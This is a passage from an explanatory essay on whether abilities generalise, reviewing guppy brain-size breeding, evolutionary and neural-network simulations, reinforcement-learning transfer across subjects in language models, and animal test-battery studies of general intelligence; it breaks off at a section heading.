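The breeding produced three large-brained and three small-brained lines of fish. After two generations, relative brain size differed by about 9% in females and 8% in males. By the fifth generation the difference was 15%, and the large-brained fish had about 12% more neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* (Boussard, Buechel and colleagues, 2020).

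In the first learning experiment, the researchers put a card with two symbols at one end of a fish's tank and a card with four at the other, and always placed food beside the same number. They later showed the cards without food and recorded which one the fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often than small-brained females, but large- and small-brained males did not clearly differ. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring.

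The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, restate their objections and reply to them:

- Small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, and so might never have met the cue and the food together. Kotrschal and colleagues answer that the fish got no other food and ate every day.
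- Large-brained fish might simply like the sight of four symbols. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant difference in preference.
- Large brains use more energy, so their owners might be hungrier and try harder. A separate test with 24 females found no significant difference in readiness to eat an unfamiliar food.
- The symbols changed size between training and testing. Kotrschal and colleagues did this on purpose, so that fish could not succeed by learning the size of the symbols.
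- Large-brained fish might see the symbols more vividly, because the part of the brain that handles vision is larger too. The reply is that the brain regions had kept the same proportions in both sets of lines.

The replies on feeding and symbol size are convincing. Those on preference and hunger are weaker, because a small test that finds no significant difference can easily miss a real one. The last reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because if every region is proportionally larger, the visual region is larger too, and better vision could still explain part of the result.

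Kotrschal and colleagues also wondered whether food was the wrong reward for males, whose breeding success depends mostly on finding females. They put 36 males through a maze once a day for two weeks, with a receptive female at the far end. Large-brained and small-brained males were about equally fast on the first day. Over the last three days, the large-brained males averaged 47 seconds and the small-brained males 86. The two groups didn't differ in how soon they set out, which counts against a difference in eagerness. Earlier tests had also found no difference in swimming speed. The evidence that the large-brained males improved faster was weaker when the analysis left out the first day (*p* = 0.064).

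If the brain-size effect in males is real, the number test did not detect it. The males may have had the ability all along, with the reward determining whether they showed it.

Brain size also affected how female guppies behaved towards predators. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, at some risk of being eaten. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues, 2015) tested guppies with a fishing lure painted to look like a pike cichlid, which eats them in the wild. Large-brained females made fewer and shorter inspections than small-brained females, but brain size made no difference in males. The large-brained females may have needed less information to judge the danger. They may also have been more cautious, though they swam at the same average speed as the others.

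### How broad the guppies' advantage was

Large-brained guppies had also done better in reversal learning, in which a fish learns that one colour hides food and then has to switch when the food moves to the other colour. In a harder version of this test, Boussard and colleagues trained 96 females to push aside a red or a yellow disc, then switched the rewarded colour ten times, with 30 trials after each switch. A fish that learned the general rule, to change colour as soon as the old one fails, should switch faster each time, as some other species do.

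The larger brain helped with parts of the task:

| Part of the test | Large-brained compared with small-brained females |
|---|---|
| Learning the first colour | No clear difference (98% and 93% correct on the last day) |
| Relearning after a switch | Steeper improvement within each set of 30 trials |
| First trial after a switch | More errors |
| Improving from one switch to the next | No difference; both groups got worse |

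Boussard and colleagues interpret the errors on the first trial as a sign of better memory. The fish could not have known that the colours had just switched, so a fish that remembered the old colour well would choose it and be wrong. The large-brained fish also relearned faster, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that they were more set in their habits, since that should have made them slower.

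Neither group showed any sign of learning the general rule. By the end of the last switch, the large-brained fish were right 68% of the time and the small-brained fish 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The test therefore can't show whether a larger brain would help a species that can learn the rule, but it does show that a 15% larger brain was not enough to give guppies this ability. Boussard and colleagues suggest that the much greater differences between species may depend on larger differences in brain size and neuron number.

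### Breeding for one part of the brain

Niclas Kolm's group at Stockholm University, which also worked on the brain-size lines, used guppies to test whether it matters which part of the brain grows. The group bred them for a large or small telencephalon relative to the rest of the brain. The telencephalon, at the front of a fish's brain, is important for memory and decision-making. After three generations, males from the large and small lines clearly differed in relative telencephalon size. An earlier experiment with males linked a larger telencephalon to better self-control, the ability to hold back from an obvious but unhelpful action.

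In *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species*, Triki, Granell-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) tested 59 females from these lines and found no difference in learning between the large and small lines. But breeding had not yet produced a significant difference in telencephalon size in females, so the result is little evidence of how a larger telencephalon affects learning.

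Triki and colleagues therefore compared individuals. A female whose telencephalon was one standard deviation larger was about 17% more likely to master a reversal at any given point in the test (*p* < 0.001). Females with a larger visual region tended to learn the first colour faster (*p* = 0.038). Overall brain size didn't predict performance on either task. The visual-region result is shaky because they tested six brain measures on two tasks, and about one in twenty such comparisons looks significant by chance. If it is real, it supports Healy and Rowe's suggestion that fish with more brain tissue for vision learn visual cues more easily. The telencephalon result is much stronger, but a correlation between individuals doesn't show that the larger telencephalon caused the better learning, as a successful breeding experiment could.

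### Selecting a score or selecting a brain

Lande's equation, which relates a change in average traits to heritable variation and selection, shows how breeding for one trait changes others. When there are several traits, *G* includes how far each pair varies together because of shared inheritance. If a breeder selects on trait 1 alone, the change in trait 2 is

Δz̄₂ = (*G*₁₂ / *G*₁₁) Δz̄₁

where *G*₁₁ is the heritable variance of trait 1 and *G*₁₂ is the heritable covariance of the two traits. Suppose that maze scores have a heritable variance of 100, and a covariance of 40 with appetite and of zero with visual learning. Breeding that raises maze scores by 20 points will then raise appetite by 8 points and leave visual learning where it was. How far abilities vary together in unselected animals is thus a first clue to how far selection on one will spread to others.

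A breeder who selects on a test score favours every trait that raises it, including hunger, calmness and a habit of using spatial cues. The score can rise very quickly, as it did in Tryon's rats, while little else improves. Varying the problems, as Thompson did, makes it harder for a rat to score well through traits that help with only one of them.

The breeders selected guppies only for brain size, so every gain in learning was a side effect. Even modest gains on number, maze and reversal tasks are therefore better evidence of breadth than a large gain on a task the breeder selected for. The use of three independent pairs of lines also makes it less likely that the gains were due to chance genetic differences. But the advantage depended on the fish's sex and the reward, and it did not extend to learning a first colour or a general rule. None of these experiments gave large-brained guppies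 as wide a set of tests as Searle's, and a direct comparison of the two breeding methods would need lines of one species, bred each way and given the same tests.

Breeders also choose which fish become parents, so they can maintain a large-brained line even though its females each have fewer young. In nature, those females would be at a disadvantage unless their larger brains helped them enough in other ways. Van der Bijl and colleagues cite a finding that when guppies from these lines lived alongside predators in semi-natural conditions, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones. Brain size made no difference to survival among males.

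## Experiments on simulated evolution and AI training

An experimenter who simulates evolution on a computer can run it for 100,000 generations and then inspect every working part of the result, which nobody can do with rats or guppies. Training experiments offer similar control because researchers can train two identical copies of a network on different tasks and then give both the same tests.

### Evolving towards changing goals

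Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, simulated the evolution of small logic circuits. Each circuit had four inputs, *x*, *y*, *w* and *z*, which could each be 0 or 1, and gave a single output. Its genome specified the wiring between its gates, and its fitness was the share of the 16 possible inputs for which it gave the right output. One goal was

(*x* XOR *y*) OR (*w* XOR *z*)

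which is true when *x* and *y* differ or when *w* and *z* differ.

Some populations had a fixed goal, while others had a goal that changed every 20 generations to a related one, for example by requiring *x* and *y* to be equal instead of different. The goals therefore combined the same kinds of parts in different ways. After a few thousand generations, when an earlier goal returned, the populations with changing goals could often meet it within one generation, through one or two mutations. The fixed-goal populations needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to adapt to such a change of goal.

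The wiring explains the difference. Under changing goals, circuits evolved one module that compared *x* with *y*, another that compared *w* with *z*, and a third that combined the results. A mutation at a key position could switch a module from detecting a difference to detecting equality without affecting the others. Circuits evolved under the fixed goal had no such modules, even though that goal divides into the same three parts.

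A population can meet an old goal again using only a kind of memory, so Parter and colleagues tested generalisation with goals new to both kinds of population, and let equal numbers of each compete. Descendants of circuits that evolved under changing goals won about 75% of contests when the new goal combined familiar parts in a new way, and about 70% when one of the parts was new. They won only half when the goal was random rather than built like the earlier ones. In a similar simulation of folding RNA molecules, descendants of the molecules that evolved under changing goals won 68% of contests on new combinations but had no clear advantage when a part was new.

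The adaptable circuits used more gates than their current goal required. Once the goal stopped changing, even slight selection for smaller circuits greatly reduced their adaptability within a few tens of generations.

These circuits are generalists only in a limited sense. Each one computes a single function at a time, but its descendants can compute others after a mutation or two. *How evolution learns to generalise* describes the same idea in terms of learning theory. Past selection can change which variants mutation tends to produce, so that later selection has more promising ones to work on. Frank's prediction, based on double descent, was about the number of connections an organism has, whereas the variety of past goals was what mattered in the circuits.

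### Evolving a readiness to learn

The circuits did not learn during their lives. Another kind of simulation combines evolution with learning:

1. Train every network in a population briefly on a task by gradient descent.
2. Score each network after its training.
3. Make the next generation from the best scorers, but copy the weights they started life with, adding small random changes.

Nothing that a parent learns passes to its offspring. Selection favours networks that learn well, whatever they can do at birth.

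One task was to keep a pole upright on a moving platform. Ordinary evolution and ordinary gradient training both produced networks that balanced it for the full 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations of selection for learning, networks that had not yet started learning balanced it for about 5 steps, no better than networks with random weights. But they pushed in the same direction, left or right, as the successful networks more often than chance.

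Another task was to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. A network with random weights needed about 1,600 passes through the facts to learn them. After 4,000 generations of selection, a network needed only 148. Over those generations, the networks' error at birth, before any learning, stayed flat or rose, so testing them only at birth would not have shown the improvement.

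The networks became faster at learning the task their ancestors had faced, which doesn't show that they would learn other tasks faster. Each generation included 100 passes of training, so a single line of descent went through 400,000 passes to save about 1,450. A species can make up the difference because every later individual benefits, but an engineer who needs only one trained network can't.

### Two ways to draw a skull

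Evolution and gradient training can also produce networks that behave identically but work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by computing the colour of each point from its position. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. The software then mutated the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. One lineage produced a picture of a skull.

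Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into standard layers. They then gave a second network the same layout, started it with random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures looked the same.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons handled features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single connection could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the last layer, and changing a connection just distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured*, because disconnected pieces of the network do the same job, and *entangled*, because features that should be independent affect one another.

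They suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. Such errors are harder to find in newer models, perhaps because the models are better organised, or because they have been trained on more of the cases they would otherwise get wrong.

The two skull networks would score the same on any test of drawing ability, but they differ in what small changes to them can produce, as Parter and colleagues' circuits did. If the same is true of larger systems, two systems with equal scores could differ in how easily they learn something new.

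The comparison is weak evidence about evolution in general because it covers only three pictures and people did the selecting. They may have preferred parents whose offspring varied in orderly ways. The evolved networks also grew gradually with no fixed target, while gradient descent had to copy a finished picture. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards one fixed target to produce similar disorder, and the circuits that evolved under a fixed goal support this expectation. The sequence of goals a network is selected or trained for may therefore matter more than whether mutations or gradients change it. This would fit the proof by Whitelam and colleagues that mutation and gradient descent can follow the same path.

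### Training a narrow skill by itself

A narrow AI system could be smaller and cheaper than a general one, and perhaps safer. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether a network can always learn a narrow skill without learning others first.

The task used *parity*, which is whether a group of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Each example had 64 bits, plus a few more that indicated which skill the network should use. Four simple skills each required computing the parity of a different group of four bits. A composite skill required computing the parity of all 16 of those bits.

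Parity is hard to learn because knowing only some of the bits doesn't help. A guess based on 15 of the 16 bits still has only an even chance of being right. But a network that can already find the parity of each of four small groups only has to combine the four results.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five skills and 40 on the composite skill alone, for up to 2 billion examples. Of the networks trained on all five skills, 27 learned the composite skill, typically within 200 million examples, but none of those trained on it alone did. Fewer networks learned the composite skill when they had one hidden layer instead of two. Of 40 such networks trained on all five skills, 19 learned it, and they took much longer. This makes sense if one layer computes the simple parities and the next combines them.

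Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that a self-driving car can learn to drive without a large library of text. The effect requires a skill that is very hard to learn directly but easy to build from simpler ones. The simpler skills were also closely related to the harder one, so the result doesn't suggest that a coding model needs training on unrelated subjects such as Roman history.

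If broad training is sometimes necessary, a developer might train broadly and then remove the unwanted skills. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two composite skills, each with its own simple skills. They removed the neurons that mattered least to one composite skill and briefly retrained what was left. The networks could recover that skill, but often they could also partly recover the other one, evidently because the two skills shared neurons in those networks. The amount of sharing varied with the network's random starting weights.

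Michaud and colleagues got better results by first training a network further on the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero, and then removing neurons. The unwanted skill didn't come back, no matter how many neurons they removed.

They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in predicting Python code. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning and retraining gave better results than training from scratch. Removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model had no separate group of Python neurons. But they tested the pruned models only on Python, so the results don't show how much of the original model's other abilities remained.

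The results do not show what makes a model general. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should eventually be able to extract the ones they want. But if its skills all depend on one shared method, it may be difficult to make a narrow model that is just as strong.

### What training on one subject does to others

A language model already has some ability in many subjects when reinforcement learning begins. Researchers can therefore reward it in one subject and measure how its ability in the others changes.

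Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 maths problems. The models improved on other maths problems, from school exercises to competition questions, but hardly changed on coding and science. Some of the larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who has which job.

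In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much more transfer between subjects in some directions than in others. They trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, and tested every copy on all four. The table shows the change in each score in percentage points.

| Training subject | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
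|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +26 | +9 | +9 | +4 |
| Science | +21 | +27 | +4 | +2 |
| Logic | +24 | +13 | +77 | +3 |
| Puzzles | +18 | +19 | +13 | +27 |

Every kind of training improved the model's performance at maths, and logic training helped almost as much as maths training did. But large gains in logic and puzzles required training on those subjects. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of maths in pre-training, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out that ability.

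Part of the apparent transfer from maths to science may come from learning to finish an answer in the required form, which a model could learn from any subject. The science test offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score 25%. The model started at about 10%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Maths training raised its score to about 20%, which is still worse than guessing.

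The order of training also mattered in a separate set of experiments. A model trained on maths and then science scored 83% in maths and 41% in science, while one trained in the reverse order scored 78% and 25%. Science training lowered logic scores whether it came before or after logic training. But a model trained on maths, science and logic mixed together scored 95% in logic, compared with 88% after logic training alone. An apparent trade-off between two subjects can thus depend on the training schedule.

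### One set of problems, two directions

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not improve everything else.

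Cheng and colleagues think training mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. They collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions before maths training, and another 16 after it. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though it might have appeared in a larger sample.

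They then built a mathematical model of the process. In its simplest case, training leaves a language model with only the strategies that the training problems favour, and it chooses among these in the same proportions as before. If *S* is the set of favoured strategies and *M* is the set that works on some new problem, the chance of choosing one that works becomes

*P*(*S* and *M*) / *P*(*S*)

where *P* stands for the probabilities before training. This can send two models in opposite directions, as a hypothetical example shows.

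| Strategy | Favoured by training? | Works on the new problem? | Model 1 before training | Model 2 before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Yes | Yes | 30% | 30% |
| Exhaustive search | Yes | No | 20% | 30% |
| Drawing a diagram | No | Yes | 10% | 40% |
| Guessing | No | No | 40% | 0% |

Before training, Model 1 chooses a working strategy 40% of the time and Model 2 does so 70% of the time. After training, Model 1 rises to 60% (30/50) because it stops guessing, while Model 2 falls to 50% (30/60) because it stops drawing diagrams. Tryon's bright rats, which preferred spatial rules, may have changed in a similar way.

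Whether a model has lost an ability can also depend on how many attempts it gets. After training, models often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. On BoxNet, a task that Qwen rarely solved before training, the share of problems solved rose from 4% to 10% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

### Training on coding tasks and games

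In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) report more consistent gains. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter open model, on 1,700 coding tasks. The reward was the share of checks on the requested work that the model passed. On tasks that changed existing software, the reward was zero if the model broke anything the tests protected. After training, the model solved more tasks on all six outside benchmarks.

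| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 20.0 points, but the largest is only four more tasks out of 20. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so those two results are not independent. Mehta and colleagues ran the trained model only once on each benchmark. They also work for Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks. Still, the combined improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001).

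The original model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything, but it failed 16 of 137 tests because it put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all 137 tests. Mehta and colleagues conclude from examples like this that training did more to make the model finish its work carefully than to teach it new knowledge about programming.

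When a task counts as complete only if a model meets every requirement, a small increase in its reliability on each one can greatly raise its score. A model that meets each of 20 independent requirements 95% of the time completes 36% of its tasks, while one that meets each 97% of the time completes 54%. Large gains on such benchmarks may therefore reflect a fairly small change in the model.

All six benchmarks test coding, so they show transfer to new kinds of coding task, not to new subjects. But careful checking is useful in other work too. Mehta and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by their group in which a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3% after it was trained on office work, with no programming tasks.

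Training on games may also improve a model's performance on other kinds of problems. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained separate copies of the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 100 maths problems, 100 coding problems or 100 game tasks that display the scene as a grid of text characters. It then tested every copy on 3,100 reasoning problems in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs. The original model got 56.0% right. Coding training raised this to 59.0%, maths training to 62.3% and game training to 63.5%.

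Models trained on games scored 1.2 points higher on the reasoning problems than models trained on maths, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts for the choice of test problems but not for chance differences between training runs. The reasoning problems also included games. Games have a further advantage as training material because one game can produce many starting positions, while a maths problem stays the same. Results on tests of competition maths and software engineering were inconclusive.

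### Why the results differ

Cheng and colleagues used the same problems for both of their models, so the starting model clearly matters. Their experiment can't show which difference between the models was responsible. For example, Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, and Qwen had not. A model that often fails to give a usable answer also has more room for easy gains in every subject. Instruction training can't explain all the disagreement, though, since Tan and colleagues found little transfer beyond maths in models with and without it.

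Transfer also depends on how close the tasks are. Maths training helped Tan and colleagues' models with new maths problems, and coding training helped Kimi with new coding problems. But people's sense of which subjects are close can be a poor guide to transfer. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, puzzle training raised science scores by twice as much as maths training did. Cheng and colleagues' model suggests that a better measure of closeness is how far two tasks reward the same strategies. This measure would be more useful if researchers could identify those strategies in advance, because calling two tasks close only after transfer has occurred doesn't explain the transfer.

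Broader training data seems to help, but not always. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training on a mix of subjects improved performance in logic, but the mixed model scored 80% in maths, slightly below the 83% of a model trained on maths alone. The parity networks needed a mix of tasks in which the simple skills were parts of the harder one. Similarly, Parter and colleagues' circuits adapted well to new goals only when those goals had a similar structure to the earlier ones. When evolution alternated between two random goals, most populations found no solution that could adapt quickly to both.

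## How abilities go together in animals

How closely abilities vary together in unselected animals suggests how much selection on one would improve the others. Researchers look for these links by giving the same set of tests to many individuals of one species. They also compare species to see whether those that do best on one task also do best on others.

### How a test battery works

A *test battery* is a set of different tests that every individual takes. If 50 mice take five tests, researchers calculate ten correlations, one for each pair of tests. They then usually run a *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted total of the five scores that captures as much of the variation between the mice as possible. This total is called the first component. If every test has a positive weight in it, researchers may treat it as a general factor like *g* in humans.

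The analysis always produces a first component, even from random numbers, so its size needs a baseline. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation, *r*, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

The first principal component explains 20% of the variance in five unrelated tests, and 40% if the tests all correlate at 0.25. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) puts the typical human figure at about 40%. But human batteries are longer, and twelve tests must correlate at about 0.35 to reach 40%. A given percentage therefore indicates a weaker link between abilities in a short battery than in a long one.

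### Mice, pigeons and a cleaner fish

The best evidence for a general factor in animals comes from mice. The psychologist Louis Matzel and his colleagues gave mice five learning tests: learning that a signal predicted a shock, avoiding something unpleasant, finding their way through a maze, telling smells apart, and finding a platform in a pool of water. In the first experiment, with 56 mice, all the scores correlated positively and the first component explained 38% of the variation, as it did in a later analysis of 241 mice. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, give a range of 38–43% for this group's work, but the fuller list by Burkart and colleagues runs from 26% to 44%.

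By the formula, 38% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.23, so scores on one test would explain only about 5% of the differences in scores on another. Still, mice that scored highly on the component also did better on tasks outside the battery. They searched a complex maze more efficiently and were better at working out what a new item meant by ruling out the familiar ones. Training the mice's working memory raised their scores on the component, mainly by improving their attention.

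Another group, led by Charles Locurto, found no general factor in a study of 60 mice, where the first component explained only 19% of the variation. In a second study, a general factor appeared only when the group excluded control tasks, which measured things like activity, from the analysis.

Flaim and Blaisdell gave 22 pigeons four touchscreen tests: learning which pictures went together, remembering a colour for up to eight seconds, adjusting when the rewarded colour switched, and pecking a target as fast as possible. They found no general factor when they analysed all four tests together. When they left out the speed test, every remaining measure counted positively towards the first component, though picture learning hardly counted at all. They had reason to doubt the speed test because they could not separate decision time from movement time. But no correlation between different tests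 was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, and they describe their analysis as underpowered. Age could also have produced some of the pattern, since the birds were between 1 and 18 years old and the older ones did worse on some tests.

The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. Its dealings with these "clients" are unusually sophisticated, which made it a promising species in which to look for a general factor. Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022), in *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*, caught 80 females on the Great Barrier Reef and got full results from 69 on three tests. The fish had to change their choice when food moved from behind a yellow triangle to behind a green disc, swim around a transparent barrier instead of bumping into it, and pick whichever of two plates showed more squares. The correlations between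 pairs of tests were 0.03, −0.14 and −0.05.

| Animals | Measures analysed | Share of first component | Share if measures were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice (first experiment) | 5 | 38% | 20% |
| Pigeons (without speed test) | 4 | 44–45% | 25% |
| Cleaner fish | 3 | 38.5% | 33% |

The percentages for the mice and the fish are almost the same, but only the mice's is far above the baseline. Chance correlations also raise the first component's percentage in small samples, so the pigeons' result is weaker than it looks.

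Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, reanalysed the fish data and reported a general factor. They averaged each fish's ranks on the three tests, then correlated each test with that average. All the correlations were positive, and the factor explained 29.9% of the variation. However, each test is part of the average, so it would correlate with the average even if it were unrelated to the other tests. Three unrelated tests would give 33% by this method, so the reanalysis supports the original conclusion.

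A better objection is that three tests may be too few or too noisy to reveal a weak general factor. Aellen and colleagues also gave the fish a second test of self-control, in which a plate of food disappeared as soon as the fish ate its favourite item. Fish that did well on this test tended to do worse on the barrier test (*r* = −0.28), although the correlation did not meet the paper's strict significance threshold. If two tests of self-control give conflicting results, at least one may be measuring something else. The result also does not extend to all fish, since Woodley of Menie and colleagues cite a study of 80 guppies that found a general factor across three learning tests.

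### How the choice of tests and analysis changes the result

Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, gave nine tests to 31 young pheasants. The resulting factor was no larger than chance would explain, judging by 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. But 14 of the 84 possible sets of six tests produced a significant factor, explaining 28–35% of the variation, so a researcher who had used one of those sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants. If the scores were unrelated, about four sets would be expected to produce a significant factor, though sets that share tests will often give the same result.

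One team analysed results from 106 chimpanzees on 15 tests and found two separate factors, one for spatial tasks. The same tests produced three factors and no general one in two-year-old children, even though the general factor was first discovered in human intelligence tests. A second team gave a similar battery to 99 chimpanzees and did find a general factor. It was about 53% heritable, and the results were stable when 86 of the animals took the tests again two years later. Burkart and colleagues point out that this general factor seemed to vanish after *rotation*, a step that redraws the factors so that each test belongs mainly to one of them. They recommend skipping rotation when looking for a general factor, because it spreads shared variation across several factors.

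Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, warn that methods of this kind can produce spurious results when researchers misapply them. They collected 555 correlations between pairs of tests. The average was 0.185 (95% interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence. Aellen and colleagues note that the correlations were still significantly positive in all four mammal species and in five of the seven bird species.

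This contradicts the mouse studies less than it seems to. If five tests all correlated with one another at 0.185, the first component would explain 35% of the variation, well within the range for Matzel's mice. So tests can correlate weakly even when a general factor explains a third of the variation.

Unreliable tests also make correlations look weaker than they are. If a mouse's score would change a lot on a second attempt, it cannot correlate strongly with anything. The standard correction is

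observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

*The repeatability of cognitive performance* combined 44 studies of 25 species and found average repeatabilities between 0.15 and 0.28. If two tests each had a reliability of 0.25, perfectly correlated abilities would produce an observed correlation of only 0.25, and an observed correlation of 0.185 would imply a true correlation of 0.74. But some tests are far more consistent. The pigeons' later reversals had a reliability of 0.82 and their reaction times 0.95, so noise is unlikely to explain the weak correlation between those two measures.

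### Correlations without a general ability

A reliable positive correlation between test scores need not come from a general ability. Many animal tests require the subject to learn which cue leads to food, so a set of tests can measure the same kind of learning several times. In one experiment that used only colour discriminations, a single factor explained 36% of the variation.

Motivation could have a similar effect. All the pigeon tests took place in the same box and used the same grain as a reward, so a hungrier bird might have done better on every one. Hunger is less likely to explain the results in Matzel's mice, because some of their tests depended on fear or on escaping from water. His group also took 21 other measurements of 43 mice, including balance, grip strength, running speed and reactions to stress. Fear, activity and sharper senses did not explain the general factor. Mice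 that scored higher on it did tend to explore more, but a drug that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without making them learn better.

An animal's health might affect all its scores at once, and so might its *genetic load*, the harmful mutations it carries. For example, a mouse with several mutations that slow its nerve signals could do badly at everything. If this were the main reason scores go together, good learners should also tend to be physically fitter, but Matzel's group found only weak and inconsistent signs of that. Aellen and colleagues add that fish have the same problem with mutations, yet their fish showed no general factor. That argument depends on the results of only three tests.

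The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out another possibility in 1916. If a brain has 100 independent parts and each test draws on 40 of them at random, any two tests will share about 16 parts. This gives a correlation of 16/40, or 0.4, even though no part is used in every test. In a more recent model, abilities are independent in infancy and then help one another develop. For example, better attention might improve memory, which then makes it easier to learn what deserves attention.

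These explanations have different consequences for selection. If two tests draw on the same parts of the brain, breeding for high scores on one should improve scores on the other, whether or not the animal has a single general ability. If the tests correlate because hungrier animals do better on both, breeding for high scores will produce hungrier animals, as it may have done with Tryon's rats.

### Do some species do better at everything?

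Burkart and colleagues use *G* for a general factor that separates species, to distinguish it from *g*, which separates individuals. The evidence for *G* in primates is fairly strong. One analysis combined nine kinds of laboratory test on 24 groups of primates, and a single ranking correctly predicted 85% of the rankings on the separate tests. Great apes ranked highest. Other studies counted published reports of innovation, tool use and learning from others in 116 primate species. Species with many reports of one tended to have many reports of the others, and larger brains. When researchers added deception and the extraction of hidden food, one factor explained 65% of the variation across 62 species.

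The species ranking based on these counts agreed with the one from laboratory tests. The counts could favour the species that people have watched most closely, but that alone would not explain the agreement. The abilities most closely tied to *G* varied most between species and had evolved fastest, which suggests that selection acted on something they share.

Such a ranking could still arise from separate specialised abilities. Suppose one species has a module for finding hidden food, a second has that module and one for using tools, and a third has both of those and one for deception. The third species would rank highest overall without any general ability. Burkart and colleagues consider this unlikely because *G* correlates with brain size. This reply isn't decisive, since extra modules would presumably take up brain tissue too.

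*G* is also harder to find among close relatives. A study of 99 animals from seven species of apes and monkeys found no sign of it in 17 tasks. Burkart and colleagues suggest that when species have similar general ability, their particular habits affect their results more. Chimpanzees and orangutans, for instance, are keener to extract food from hard-to-reach places than gorillas and bonobos are, which would help them with puzzle boxes but not with every test.

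In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues published the largest experiment on self-control across species, which covered 36 species of mammals and birds. In one of its two tasks, an animal learned to take food from an opaque cylinder by reaching in at the end. The experimenters then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal had to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the food. Species with larger brains did better.

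Lucon-Xiccato's group gave guppies a version of this task, as described in *Inhibitory control in teleost fish* (2024). The guppies' success rate was indistinguishable from that of most of the mammals and birds, though guppy brains are at least 100 times smaller. Only monkeys, apes and, in a later study, members of the crow family clearly did better. Guppies raised behind opaque walls did just as well as those raised in glass tanks, so familiarity with transparent surfaces does not seem to explain the result.

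The guppies' result may depend more on the task than on the guppies' ability. In another experiment, zebrafish got around a transparent barrier much faster than three other species of fish, apparently because they followed the smell of the fish on the other side. When smell or eagerness can change a species' rank, one task is a poor measure of its intelligence. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) argues that all nonhuman vertebrates can do the same kinds of thinking, and that apparent differences in kind come from failing to allow for such features of the tests.

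### Specialists

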